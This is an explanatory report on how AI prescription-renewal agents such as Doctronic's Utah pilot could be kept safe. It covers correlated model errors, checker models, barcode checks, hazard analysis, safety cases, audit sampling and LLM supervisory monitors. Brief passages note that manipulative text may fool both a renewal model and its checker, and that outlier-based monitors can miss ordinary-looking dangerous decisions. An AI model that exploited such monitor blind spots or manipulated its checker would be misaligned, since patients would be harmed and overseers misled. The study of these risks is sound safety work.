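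Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random among three wrong answers would have produced agreement a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design shared more errors. But the larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when different companies had built them, so buying the checker from another supplier may help less than a company expects.

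Those were test questions, whereas a checker reviewing a renewal has the easier job of finding a flaw in a specific proposal. The medical evidence is mixed. Combining models helped in the NOHARM study, but the second model in Gringras's test missed most of the harmful omissions. Its scoring rules were too lenient, so a company should give its checker specific questions. A checker is much less likely to wrongly answer yes to "Is there a potassium result from the past year?" than to "Is this renewal appropriate?"

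A company can also make the checker more independent by giving it the original conversation and records instead of the first model's summary. If the first model left spironolactone out of its summary, a checker that read only the summary could not detect the omission. The checker should reach its own decision before it sees the first model's, and any disagreement should go to a physician. If the models could discuss the case until they agreed, they might settle on the answer that was argued more persuasively, even if it was wrong.

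The company can measure how much the two models' mistakes still overlap by planting errors in old cases and counting how many both models miss. Text that manipulates the first model may also manipulate the second, so some of the planted cases should include text written to do this. Even if the second model passes these tests, the system should use a hard stop wherever a fixed rule can catch the error.

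### Barcode and image checks of the product

A correct renewal can still lead to the wrong tablets in the vial. Barcode scanning very reliably catches someone taking 40 mg lisinopril from the shelf instead of 10 mg, but the code identifies the bottle, not its contents. Scanning misses the error if a worker scans the right bottle and pours from another, or if someone has returned leftover tablets to the wrong bottle.

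A camera system compares the shape, colour and markings of the tablets themselves with reference images. It can catch both of those mistakes, but it may confuse tablets that look alike or reject a familiar drug from a new manufacturer. Even at the 98.5% accuracy of the University of Michigan's model, an average American pharmacy would get about 18 wrong results a week.

Most of the camera's alarms would probably be false, because vials rarely hold the wrong product. Suppose that 10 vials in 10,000 hold the wrong tablets, and that the camera flags nearly all of those and 1.5% of the correct vials. Staff would see about 150 false alarms and 10 real ones, and might come to dismiss them all. A pharmacy can reduce this risk by making staff rescan the bottle and photograph the tablets again after an alarm, instead of letting them override it with one click.

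Barcode scans and camera checks work well together because they use different evidence. Both would fail if a faulty database entry linked the product code to the wrong reference image, so someone at the pharmacy should verify each new product's entry by hand before the machines use it.

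## Hazard analysis, safety cases and autonomous devices already authorised

Formularies, hard stops and second models each prevent some unsafe renewals, but before release someone has to decide whether together they prevent enough for the AI to act without a clinician's approval. In aviation and other hazardous industries, engineers prepare for that decision with a *hazard analysis*, a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm. They then write a *safety case*, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

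### Two methods of hazard analysis

The best-known method of hazard analysis in hospitals is *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), which they adopted from the aerospace and car industries in the 1990s. A team breaks a process into steps and lists how each could go wrong. It scores every failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three scores to decide what to fix first.

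The scores depend heavily on who gives them. In *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety* (Anjalee, Rutter and Samaranayake, 2021), two teams of pharmacists analysed the same hospital dispensary in Sri Lanka. One team scored copying a wrong dose or frequency onto a label at 36 out of 100, and the other scored it at 6.

Teams also overlook failures. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared two English hospital teams' predictions about two antibiotics with 22 incidents that staff had reported. The teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of them. Seven of the nine they missed were doses that patients never received. Shebl and colleagues also object to multiplying the scores, because the scores are only rankings. A common, minor failure can get the same result as a rare, serious one. For example,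 if two failures are equally hard to detect, severity 3 and frequency 8 give the same result as severity 8 and frequency 3.

FMEA starts from steps that fail, but a renewal can be dangerous when nothing has failed. The patient may answer truthfully, the network may return every record it holds and the AI may apply the guideline correctly, yet a recent hospital admission can still be missed. *System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) is designed to find such cases. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose leg sensors produced a false landing signal as the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but nobody had written a requirement for the software to ignore the signal, so the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

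STPA has four steps. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. For each control action, they ask whether it could be dangerous to omit it, take it, take it at the wrong time, stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, they work out why each dangerous action might occur and write requirements to prevent it.

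According to Leveson and Thomas's handbook, STPA has found every problem the older methods found, and more, at lower cost. But Leveson developed the method, and the handbook bases those comparisons on presentations at her own university's workshops. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) calls STPA labour-intensive and dependent on experts. That could be a heavy burden for a start-up with 190 drugs on its formulary, although many of the drugs share hazards.

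### A blood thinner renewed for a patient who is bleeding

Suppose a 74-year-old man takes apixaban to prevent strokes. Two weeks ago he began taking ibuprofen for a sore knee, and his stomach has started to bleed. He has noticed black stools but blames his iron tablets, which can also cause them. He asks an AI to renew the apixaban.

The losses to prevent are a serious bleed and a stroke. Micheletta, Ferrara and colleagues (2022), in *Proactive Risk Assessment through Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, had to balance the same two risks when they analysed the use of blood thinners around surgery. A renewal system can therefore do harm in several ways:

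- It renews the drug for a patient who is bleeding.
- It refuses a patient who is not bleeding, and he runs out and has a stroke.
- It renews before a blood result arrives, or escalates so late that he runs out while waiting.
- It renews for 90 days on the basis of answers that may be out of date within a week.

The table analyses the first of these for a service like Doctronic's, once a physician no longer approves renewals in advance but a pharmacist still reviews them.

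| Why the AI might renew | Existing barriers | What an absent physician might have done | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| He does not recognise black stools as bleeding | The AI's questions about side effects; the pharmacist's questions at the counter | Read his answers and telephoned him | Ask about black stools, faintness and unusual tiredness separately, and escalate any "yes" or unclear answer |
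| The bleeding is slow and causes no symptoms | Blood tests in his own doctor's chart | Asked for a recent blood count | Escalate if there is no recent blood count |
| He does not mention the ibuprofen | The AI's questions about other medicines; the pharmacist, if he bought it there | Asked what he takes for pain | Ask about common painkillers by name, and escalate if he takes one |
| A hospital stopped the apixaban, but the fill record still shows it | The pharmacist's call to the prescriber | Contacted the hospital | Ask about recent hospital care, and escalate until someone confirms the prescription |
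| A record search fails and looks like a clean result | Automated alerts | Noticed the blank | Treat an empty search as missing information |

The third column shows the most that patients could lose, because a hurried physician would do few of these things. If the bleeding questions and laboratory results that Utah's AI office proposed in May are in force, they would meet part of the first two requirements. If a service also removed pharmacist review, no health professional would speak to the man before he got his tablets.

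Escalation alone does not make him safe. If he has black stools, he needs urgent care the same day. If he has no symptoms and no blood count, he needs a test, and apixaban while he waits for it. A few days' supply would be enough, but Doctronic's shortest renewal is 30 days. The practical fallback in Utah is a pharmacist's emergency refill, so the system still relies on the pharmacist when the AI does not renew the prescription.

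### From requirements to a safety case

A safety case begins with a specific claim, such as "the AI may renew apixaban without a physician's prior approval for adults on a stable dose with a recent normal blood count". The developer must then show that the system meets each requirement in the table. For the painkillers, the developer might test the AI on several hundred invented patients who use ibuprofen under various brand names and report how many the AI escalated. If the evidence for any requirement is weak, the developer can narrow the claim, add a safeguard or keep the physician's prior approval.

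England has standards for such documents. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that DCB0129 covers manufacturers of health software and DCB0160 covers the organisations that use it. Under DCB0129, a manufacturer must manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. The organisation using the software needs its own assessment because software that is safe in one clinic may be dangerous in another where nobody responds to the cases it escalates.

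The current versions (4.2 of DCB0129 and 3.2 of DCB0160) date from 2018. Health and care bodies must "have regard to" them, a weaker duty than compliance. Parliament has since allowed the standards to be made binding, including on software suppliers, but NHS England expects those powers to be used only for future versions. It also accepts that the current versions do not adequately address AI. Its focus groups wanted more monitoring after launch and stronger enforcement. A consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*.

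*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* gives an example of how to produce evidence for a safety case. It concerns the AI Clinician, a research system that recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers defined four kinds of hazardous treatment decision and used past patients' records to compare how often the AI and the clinicians chose them. The AI chose three kinds less often than the clinicians did, and there was no significant difference for the fourth. Retraining the AI with a penalty for hazardous decisions made it safer without worsening its overall performance. However, the clinicians may have had good reasons for their decisions that the records did not contain, and the AI's recommendations were not used to treat patients.

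Dora, an automated telephone assistant, is closer to a renewal agent because it questions patients itself. *Ethics in conversation* (2023), which builds a similar argument around ethical questions, reports that 12 NHS trusts had commissioned Dora. In a study of follow-up after cataract surgery, Dora's recommendations had 94% sensitivity and 86% specificity, judged against an ophthalmologist who did not know its decisions. In Utah, by contrast, the reviewing physicians saw the AI's recommendation first.

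Suppose an AI detected bleeding as accurately as Dora detected problems after surgery, and 50 of 10,000 patients requesting a blood thinner were bleeding. The AI would miss about three of them and needlessly escalate about 1,400 other patients. Dora's true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 85%, in which case the AI would miss seven or eight. A safety case would have to justify those misses and show that enough clinicians were available to handle the escalations.

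Safety cases can also mislead the people who write them. A Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review, by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case missed the danger, partly because they assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A company that wants to withdraw its physicians also has a reason to look for reassuring evidence, so someone independent should try to refute its safety case.

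### Insulin pumps that set the dose

Automated insulin dosing is the closest precedent for an AI that renews medicines, because software sets how much of a drug a patient receives and no clinician approves each dose. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, an algorithm calculates the dose and a pump delivers it. Users usually still enter their meals and can switch to manual control, so the patient supervises the system.

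When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised Tandem's Control-IQ algorithm in December 2019, it set "special controls" for all devices of this type. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) lists them, and many have a plausible equivalent for renewals:

| FDA's requirement for insulin controllers | Possible equivalent for a renewal agent |
|---|---|
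| Clinical data from the intended patients, for each type of insulin unless the maker can justify an exception | Separate results for each group of medicines |
| Glucose readings only from types of sensor that FDA accepts | Decisions based only on records of known age and completeness |
| Safe treatment when devices lose contact | A plan for patients whose records the AI cannot retrieve |
| A stored record of commands, confirmations, faults and alarms | A record of what the AI asked, found and sent, and whether the pharmacy supplied it |
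| Proof that the final design controls every hazard | A test of every requirement in the hazard analysis, on the version that patients will use |

According to Innolitics, which publishes summaries of FDA clearances, the Omnipod 5 pump delivers no more than a preset background rate of insulin when it has received no sensor data for 20 minutes, and resumes full automation when a valid reading arrives. This fallback works because someone chose a suitable rate for the patient beforehand. A renewal agent has no equivalent setting that is safe for everyone.

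In the main trial of Control-IQ, which Brown and colleagues published in 2019, 168 people with type 1 diabetes spent six months using either the automated system or a sensor and pump without it. Time in the target glucose range rose from 61% before the trial to 71% during it in the automated group, and stayed at 59% in the other group. Nobody had a severe episode of low glucose, but one person in the automated group developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin. With only 112 people using the automated system, the trial could not rule out a six-month rate of severe low glucose of almost 3%, by the rule of three.

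MobiHealthNews quotes FDA's warning that the controller could miscalculate or delay a dose, or deliver the wrong amount after losing contact with another device. In 2024, Tandem corrected an iPhone app that kept crashing and restarting, which drained the pump's battery and could shut the pump down unexpectedly. FDA put the recall in its most serious class and reported 224 injuries and no deaths. The dosing algorithm had worked correctly, and the harm came from an interaction between the app and the battery, which is the kind of problem STPA is designed to find.

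### A camera that diagnoses eye disease

In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to screen people with diabetes for retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers her to a specialist or advises another test in 12 months. No doctor has to read the photographs first, and the maker accepts liability for the software's errors.

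In the pivotal trial, published that year, Abràmoff and colleagues recruited 900 people with diabetes at ten primary-care sites. The software correctly identified 87.2% of those with more than mild disease, against a target of 85%, and 90.7% of those without it, against a target of 82.5%. It missed about one in eight of the patients who should have been referred. That may be tolerable because the disease usually progresses slowly, patients return for another test, and many would otherwise not have been screened.

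The trial is a good model for Utah because its reference standard used more information than the software had. Expert readers graded wider photographs of the retina and three-dimensional scans. In a comparable renewal trial, the AI would decide from its interview and the fill record, while a separate panel would decide from the full medical chart and new blood tests. The panel would see a high potassium level that both the AI and Doctronic's reviewing physician could miss.

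### Why Sedasys disappeared

Johnson & Johnson's Sedasys machine gave the sedative propofol to patients having routine examinations of the bowel or stomach. It monitored their oxygen, breathing and responsiveness and reduced or stopped the drug if sedation became too deep. Pink Sheet's *J&J Appeals FDA "Not-Approvable" Letter For Sedasys Sedation System* reports that FDA's advisers supported approval if a team of three was present. FDA nevertheless rejected the machine in 2010. Johnson & Johnson's *FDA grants premarket approval PMA for the SEDASYS system* reports that the agency approved it in 2013, but only for healthy patients.

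The company withdrew Sedasys in March 2016, saying it wanted to focus on other devices, according to AORN's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System*. MIT Technology Review's *Automated Anesthesiologist Suffers a Painful Defeat* (2016) attributes the withdrawal to poor sales and resistance from doctors and nurses. A US government summary, NCSES's *Case study*, adds that anaesthesiologists' opposition had helped limit the machine to too few procedures. None of these accounts cites patient injuries as a reason.

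The restrictions that made Sedasys safer also made it harder to sell. It was meant to save the cost of an anaesthesiologist, but only for the easiest patients, and clinics still needed trained staff in the room. A renewal company could face the same problem if it had to pay physicians to handle escalations for a short list of low-risk drugs. It would then have a financial reason to add riskier drugs or escalate less. Either change should count as a new claim in its safety case, with its own evidence.

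### Comparison with a renewal agent

| | Insulin controller | Eye screening | Sedasys | Renewal agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How soon an error shows | Minutes to hours | Months, often at the next test | Seconds to minutes | Days to months, or never |
| What shows it | Glucose readings | A later eye examination | Oxygen, breathing and responsiveness | A blood test or an injury that someone links to the renewal |
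| Task | Dosing one drug | Detecting one disease | Giving one drug during two procedures | Judging about 190 drugs for many conditions |
| Software | Version reviewed by FDA | Version reviewed by FDA | Version reviewed by FDA | Language models, which can change often |

An insulin controller can correct many of its own mistakes because they show up in the next glucose readings. The readings also help with faults outside the software. *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* describes infusion tubes that kink, leak or become blocked, and the sensor would show the resulting rise in glucose. An AI that wrongly renews lisinopril receives no reading of the patient's potassium. Good results with insulin pumps are therefore weak evidence of how safe renewals would be, although the rules on inputs, logs and lost connections would still be useful.

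Eye screening is a better guide to how much evidence a renewal agent needs. Its errors, like a renewal agent's, take a long time to appear, so its developers had to measure them in a trial before release.

A renewal agent also has a much broader task than any of the three devices. A company could address this by treating each group of medicines as a separate product with its own hazard analysis and trial. Utah's rule that each group must leave phase one separately is a step in that direction.

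The software may be the hardest part to keep unchanged. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested 34 models on 200 radiology questions under six conditions, such as answering from memory or searching for evidence. The conditions explained more of the variation in every safety measure than the model family did, and greater accuracy did not reliably make the answers safer. A renewal company that kept the same model but changed how it retrieved patients' records might therefore have to repeat its safety tests.

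Regulators can allow such changes without a full new review each time by using a *predetermined change control plan*, in which the developer specifies in advance what it may change and within what limits. The FDA already uses these plans, and a British national commission recommended them in 2026, according to Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare*. Britain's medicines regulator had accepted all of the commission's recommendations by November, but Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) notes that the law has not yet changed. For a renewal agent, such a plan could let the developer make a question about black stools clearer after repeating the bleeding tests, but require a new safety case before the AI escalated fewer patients on blood thinners.

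## Monitoring after human review is withdrawn

Developers build a safety case from what they know before release. Once an AI sends renewals to pharmacies without a physician's approval, an unsafe renewal looks like any other completed renewal, so someone has to search for it. In Utah, a pharmacist would still review each prescription, so monitoring mainly has to find errors that both the AI and the pharmacist missed.

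### Auditing a sample of renewals

In the last phase of Doctronic's agreement, physicians would review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Suppose the AI approves 10,000 renewals in a month and 10 of them are unsafe. Each unsafe renewal has a 95% chance of being left out of a 5% sample, so the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. For a 10% sample, the chance is about 65%. Reviewers must also recognise the error. If they recognise half of the unsafe renewals they review, the chance of finding at least one drops to about 22% with a 5% sample and 40% with a 10% sample.

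If the errors continue at the same rate, later samples will eventually include one. With a 5% sample, it takes six months to reach a 95% chance of including an error, and with a 10% sample, it takes three. In six months, the AI would have approved 60 unsafe renewals.

Reviewing a fixed percentage of renewals produces a very small sample at a small service. Doctronic's AI completed fewer than 600 renewals in the first nine months of 2026, or at most 67 a month on average, so a 5% to 10% sample would be three to seven renewals a month. A minimum number would be a better rule, such as 300 renewals a month, or every renewal if there are fewer.

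Physicians can find more errors with the same effort by concentrating on risky drugs and patients. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 renewals are for blood thinners, steroids or patients who were recently in hospital, and that these include six of the ten unsafe renewals. If the physicians take 300 of their 500 reviews from this risky group and 200 from the rest, their chance of including at least one unsafe renewal rises from 40% to 89%. They still need the other 200, because the company may be wrong about which renewals are risky. If all ten unsafe renewals were in the supposedly safer group, the weighted sample would have only a 20% chance of including one.

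The company also has to correct for the weighting when it estimates the error rate. Two unsafe renewals in 500 reviews is a raw rate of 0.4%. But if both came from the risky group, where physicians reviewed three in ten renewals, the corrected estimate is about seven unsafe renewals among all 10,000, or 0.07%.

In its agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic promises a "structured sampling approach" but does not explain how it will choose the cases. In its April letter, the Utah Department of Commerce described the sampling as random. The company should at least not control the selection, since it could pick easy cases.

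To limit automation bias, reviewers should decide whether they would renew a prescription before they learn what the AI did. The audit should include requests the AI escalated as well as those it approved, because hiding the AI's answer doesn't help if the sample contains only approvals. Including escalated requests would also reveal needless escalations. The reviewers also need the patient's chart.

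Physicians also disagree with each other, so a disagreement rate means little without a human comparison. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy expects companies to publish such a comparison every quarter, along with the pilot's current phase and a description of the disputed cases. Doctronic's 2025 agreement does not require this. The agreement's review method could not supply the comparison anyway, because the second physician saw only disputed renewals. To measure how often physicians disagree, both would have to judge the same cases independently, including undisputed ones.

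### Reports, records and outcomes

Audits examine decisions, but other signals can show what happened to the patient. Many of them never reach a company that sees her once:

| Signal | What it could reveal | Whether the company can obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| A pharmacist's escalation | An interaction, a duplicate or an odd dose | Yes, often before the patient gets the medicine |
| A patient's complaint or request for a doctor | Side effects or a mistaken renewal | Yes, if she connects the problem with the renewal |
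| Later pharmacy fills | Whether another doctor changed the drug or dose | Yes, if it has permission to search the network again |
| Blood tests and blood pressure | Harm that has not yet caused symptoms | Only with access to her records, or if she sends the results |
| A hospital admission | Serious injury | Rarely, unless she reports it or someone links the records |
| A death | The worst outcome | Almost never without a search of death records |

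Pharmacists are the best early source of information about problems with renewals. A pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of a patient renewing lisinopril, while Doctronic's AI cannot (quoted in Drug Topics, 2026). However, a pharmacist who settles a problem by calling the patient's own doctor may never tell Doctronic. A low escalation rate could therefore mean either that the renewals are good or that pharmacists are solving problems without reporting them to Doctronic.

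Pharmacy fill records don't show why a patient stopped collecting a drug. A patient who reacts badly to one tablet may not collect any more, and her record would look the same if she had recovered or moved away. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy noted in its May memorandum that a chart can document a reaction to a single dose. August AI's pilot will be better integrated with electronic health records, according to KPCW, so it might obtain some of this information.

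The company can also message every patient one week and one month after the renewal to ask about new symptoms, hospital visits and changes of medicine. But patients who are in hospital or have died won't answer, so staff should telephone a sample of those who don't reply.

The state could find many of the serious outcomes itself. Utah's Department of Health and Human Services, which joined the state's AI policy process in October according to FOX 13 News, keeps death records and a database of insurance claims. It could search both for patients whose prescriptions the AI renewed. Claims arrive months late and leave out uninsured people, who may be especially drawn to a $4 renewal, but the search could find serious outcomes even if no one suspected the AI of contributing to them.

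The department should look for the specific injuries that each drug can cause, because a rise in these is easier to detect than a rise in all hospital admissions. Suppose that 10,000 patients normally have 100 admissions a month between them, including two for internal bleeding. Chance alone could easily move the total up or down by 20, so ten extra admissions would go unnoticed. If all ten were for internal bleeding, they would stand out immediately in a count of bleeds. The department should also compare the AI's patients with similar patients whose doctors renewed the same drug.

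### Noticing that the error rate has changed

A *control chart* plots the number of errors found each month against a limit that chance alone would rarely exceed. Suppose physicians audit 1,000 renewals a month and normally find five unsafe ones. For rare events, the standard deviation is roughly the square root of the average, here about 2.2. Engineers usually set the limit three standard deviations above the average, so finding 12 in a month would raise an alarm.

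A *sequential test* uses each result as it arrives rather than at the end of the month. One common version, the cumulative sum (CUSUM), keeps a running score. If the test is designed to detect a doubling in the rate of unsafe renewals from 0.5% to 1%, each unsafe renewal adds 1 to the score and each acceptable one subtracts 0.0073, but the score never falls below zero. An unsafe renewal changes the score much more because it is twice as likely at the higher rate, whereas an acceptable one is almost equally likely at both. At the normal rate, 1,000 reviews add about 5 and subtract about 7, so the score keeps returning to zero. At the doubled rate, they add about 10 and subtract about 7, so the score tends to rise.

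| Alarm | False alarms at the normal rate | Average time to notice a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 12 unsafe renewals in a month | One in about 15 years | 3.3 months |
| 10 unsafe renewals in a month | One in about 2.6 years | 1.8 months |
| Running score of 5 | One in about 2 years | 1.4 months |

The running score detects the doubling somewhat faster than a monthly limit with a similar number of false alarms, but the number of reviews matters more than the choice of test. Detection takes about 1,400 reviews, which would take Doctronic more than 16 years at seven reviews a month.

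An alarm can go off even if the AI has not become worse. The company may have added riskier drugs, which is a good reason to keep a separate score for each group of medicines. Or the reviewers may have become stricter, which the company can test by putting old cases back in their queue without telling them.

Some faults show up much sooner in figures that require no medical judgement. If the share of record searches that return nothing jumps from 3% to 15% in an hour, the connection has probably failed. The software can detect this and escalate every request until someone repairs the connection.

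### Testing again after an update

An update can suddenly change the error rate, so the company should test the new version before patients use it. It can run both versions on, say, 2,000 past requests and examine the cases where they differ. If the new version approves 40 requests that the old one escalated and escalates 30 that the old one approved, the approval rate rises by only half a percentage point, but 70 patients would have received a different decision. Physicians can focus on those 70 cases, especially the 40 new approvals. The company should run each request several times because the model's answers can vary.

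After that, the new version can run in *shadow mode*, in which it processes live requests but its decisions have no effect. This can reveal problems that old cases don't contain, such as a change in how the pharmacy network formats its records.

Doctronic's agreement provides for regular updates to clinical guidelines and safety settings, and for using patients' outcomes to train the AI, but it does not require a new round of physician review after such changes. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello has warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes significant changes to an accepted tool with less scrutiny than it first received. A reasonable rule would again require prior physician approval for each group of medicines after any change to the model, its instructions or its data sources, until that group had passed a fixed number of reviews.

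### A stopping rule in numbers

A company should decide when it will stop before it has a reason to argue about it. For a service that audits 1,000 renewals a month in each group of medicines and normally finds five unsafe ones, the rule might be:

| What happens | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| A physician judges that a renewal may have caused a death or hospital admission | Pause AI renewals for that group the same day |
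| The AI issues one renewal that a hard stop should have blocked | Pause every group that relies on the same rule |
| The running score reaches 5 | Return the group to prior physician approval within 24 hours |
| More than 10% of record searches return nothing in an hour | Escalate all requests automatically until the searches work |

After an alarm from the running score, the system could restart only after physicians had reviewed 1,000 more renewals before issue and found no more than five unsafe. A system whose error rate was still 1% would have about a 7% chance of passing. One that had returned to 0.5% would have about a 62% chance, so the rule would sometimes delay a system that had recovered.

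Utah has a rule of this kind for pilots that diagnose and treat patients, such as Nolla Health's. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires those companies to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, which pauses the AI's independent decisions and restores physician review of every case. Doctronic's agreement has no equivalent. The state can end the pilot at any time, for any reason, but the agreement sets no numerical threshold at which the state must act and no deadline for reporting an injury.

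Whoever receives the alarm needs the authority to pause the service without asking the managers responsible for its revenue. The company must also find the patients who have already received the affected prescriptions. If the AI missed an interaction between lisinopril and spironolactone, for example, the company should search its logs for everyone taking both, call them and alert their pharmacies.

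A company can restore physician review only if it has enough physicians. A service that handles 10,000 renewals a month receives about 330 a day, and reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 28 hours of physicians' time daily. If the company had kept only enough physicians to audit a sample, pausing the AI would leave patients without medicine, so the company would have a strong reason to keep the AI running.

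### Language models as monitors

A language model can review every conversation, which no physician would have time to do. Doctronic's agreement provides for this kind of review, called *LLM as a judge*, but gives no figures for the judge's accuracy.

Such a judge could be very useful for choosing which cases physicians review. Suppose it flags eight of the ten unsafe renewals in 10,000 and 2% of the safe ones. Physicians would then find eight unsafe renewals among 208 flagged cases, while 208 randomly chosen cases would include one only about a fifth of the time. Even a judge that caught only one of the ten would do better than chance if it raised no more false alarms. But it would leave nine unsafe renewals among the cases it did not flag, so a company would be wrong to treat those cases as safe, and physicians should always audit some of them.

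Research on language models as judges of medical answers supports this limited role. In *MedHELM* (2025), Bedi and colleagues found that a panel of models agreed with clinicians' ratings slightly better than clinicians agreed with each other (0.47 against 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement). This is encouraging for judging general quality, though it also shows how little clinicians agree. However, the second model in Gringras's study missed most of the harmful omissions. That weakness matters more for renewals, because the typical dangerous error is a missing test or question.

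The US government is funding a more ambitious monitor through ADVOCATE, a four-year, $62.7 million programme to develop AI agents for people with heart failure. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which funds high-risk medical research, runs the programme. It wants the agents to connect to patients' records and to write and modify prescriptions, which is more than Doctronic's AI is allowed to do. A separate *supervisory agent* would monitor them for unsafe recommendations and for situations unlike those they were built for.

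Stanford University is building the supervisory agent in three stages, according to ARPA-H. A filter looks for outliers, fixed rules screen the recommendations, and an auditing agent then investigates in depth and gives reasons for its findings that a person can inspect. Each stage uses more computing power than the one before, which makes it practical to monitor every decision. However, a dangerous recommendation may look ordinary. Continuing lisinopril is usually right for a patient with heart failure, so an outlier filter might not flag the recommendation even if the patient's latest potassium result was missing. If only unusual cases went on to the later stages, the auditing agent would never examine this one.

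The programme's manager, Haider Warraich, considers the supervisory agent harder to build than the agents that treat patients. He told Fierce Healthcare in *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents* that he would like the supervisor to be open source, which would let outsiders test it. The supervisor is meant to work for any disease, so a renewal service might eventually use it. ARPA-H has hired the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory to evaluate the programme independently, and Kaiser Permanente plans shadow-mode tests and randomised trials. The randomised trials could show whether the supervisor prevents harm, which can't be determined by measuring how often it agrees with clinicians.

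### Outside evaluators

Mello pointed out in March 2026 that Utah launched its first pilot without an arrangement like the one with Johns Hopkins. The state has since begun an outside review, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy notes that the law also requires it to audit companies while their agreements are in force. The office says it verifies the key figures but does not explain how.

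In October, Utah announced a network of outside evaluators that includes Stanford's Clinical Excellence Research Center, the Coalition for Health AI and several companies. Mark Sendak, who heads one of the companies, Vega Health, told FOX 13 News that the evaluators will assess a product's expected benefit, the ways it could fail and what evidence would change the decision to approve it. The state still makes that decision. TechBuzz News also describes unpaid volunteer clinicians who have about a week to comment on a proposal of 20 to 50 pages. Both groups mostly assess whether a product should enter the sandbox, so neither can replace people who examine real renewals month after month.

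For Nolla and the other pilot that treats patients, the state promises that technical auditors and academic health organisations will review anonymised decision logs. This protects privacy and lets these evaluators check the AI's reasoning. But they can't match an anonymous log to a hospital admission, so they could confirm that the AI followed its rules without learning that the patient was harmed. A state health department could match the records and give the evaluators only the results. The evaluators should also choose the cases themselves and be free to publish their findings, whoever pays them.

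### Incident reports

Existing reporting systems could pick up some of the remaining harm. Doctors, pharmacists and patients can report a suspected drug reaction to the FDA's MedWatch programme, and the Institute for Safe Medication Practices collects reports of medication errors. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006) and found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. At that rate, 50 injuries would produce about three reports. A rise to six reports could mean that injuries had doubled or that a news story had prompted more people to report them.

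Hospital staff who don't know that AI renewed a prescription will name the drug when they report a suspected side effect, but leave out the AI. In Utah the pharmacist does know, so the pharmacy could note the AI renewal on the label, with a number to call.

Even a few reports can reveal a kind of failure that nobody had thought to test for. If one pharmacist reports that the AI renewed a drug a hospital had stopped, the company can check every patient with a recent admission to find out how often this has happened. The report is only useful if it reaches someone who can run that check, so MedWatch and the institute would need to pass such cases to the company and the state quickly.

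## Legal permission and responsibility for harm

Monitoring can reveal that an AI renewal injured a patient, but someone still has to take responsibility for the decision and pay for her care. When a doctor wrongly renews a medicine, the patient knows whom to sue, a licensing board can discipline the doctor, and the doctor's insurer usually pays any damages. These arrangements are designed for decisions made by a licensed person. Utah has suspended some of its rules so that an AI can take the prescriber's place, but it cannot suspend federal law.

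### Rules that assume a licensed prescriber

Every American state reserves the practice of medicine, including most prescribing, for people it has licensed. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* ranks unlicensed practice first among the legal concerns about Doctronic, because the AI makes clinical judgements that only licensed professionals may make. To address this, Utah agreed not to enforce its licensing laws against the company's renewals.

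The federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act separately requires that a pharmacy supply a prescription drug only on the order of a "practitioner licensed by law", and refill it only if the prescriber has authorised the refill. Sara Gerke, who wrote about the pilot in the New England Journal of Medicine with I. Glenn Cohen and Ravi Parikh, told Technology Networks that the plain meaning of the phrase is a licensed human, so the pilot "might be a violation" of federal law. She also said in a release from her university's Illinois News Bureau that a state waiver does not automatically make the technology legal under federal law.

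States decide who is licensed, but Utah did not license Doctronic's AI when it allowed it to authorise renewals. It only promised not to act against unlicensed practice. Doctronic would have a better argument that the licensed physician named on every renewal could count as the prescriber. That is plausible in phase one, when a physician approves each renewal. Once the AI sends renewals directly to pharmacies, the named physician may never have seen the request, and a court would have to decide whether approving a general protocol amounts to authorising each refill. Nurses already renew medicines under protocols that doctors sign, but unlike the AI, they are licensed.

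Under the federal act, a drug that a pharmacy supplies without a valid prescription counts as misbranded, so a pharmacy could violate the act even if it followed Utah's rules.

### Whether the AI is a medical device

A medical device of this kind would normally need the FDA's authorisation before patients used it. National Law Review's *FDA Oversight of AI Software Developed by Health Care Providers* quotes the legal definition of a device, which covers machines and related articles intended for treating or preventing disease. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that makes recommendations to health professionals. To qualify, the software must let professionals "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

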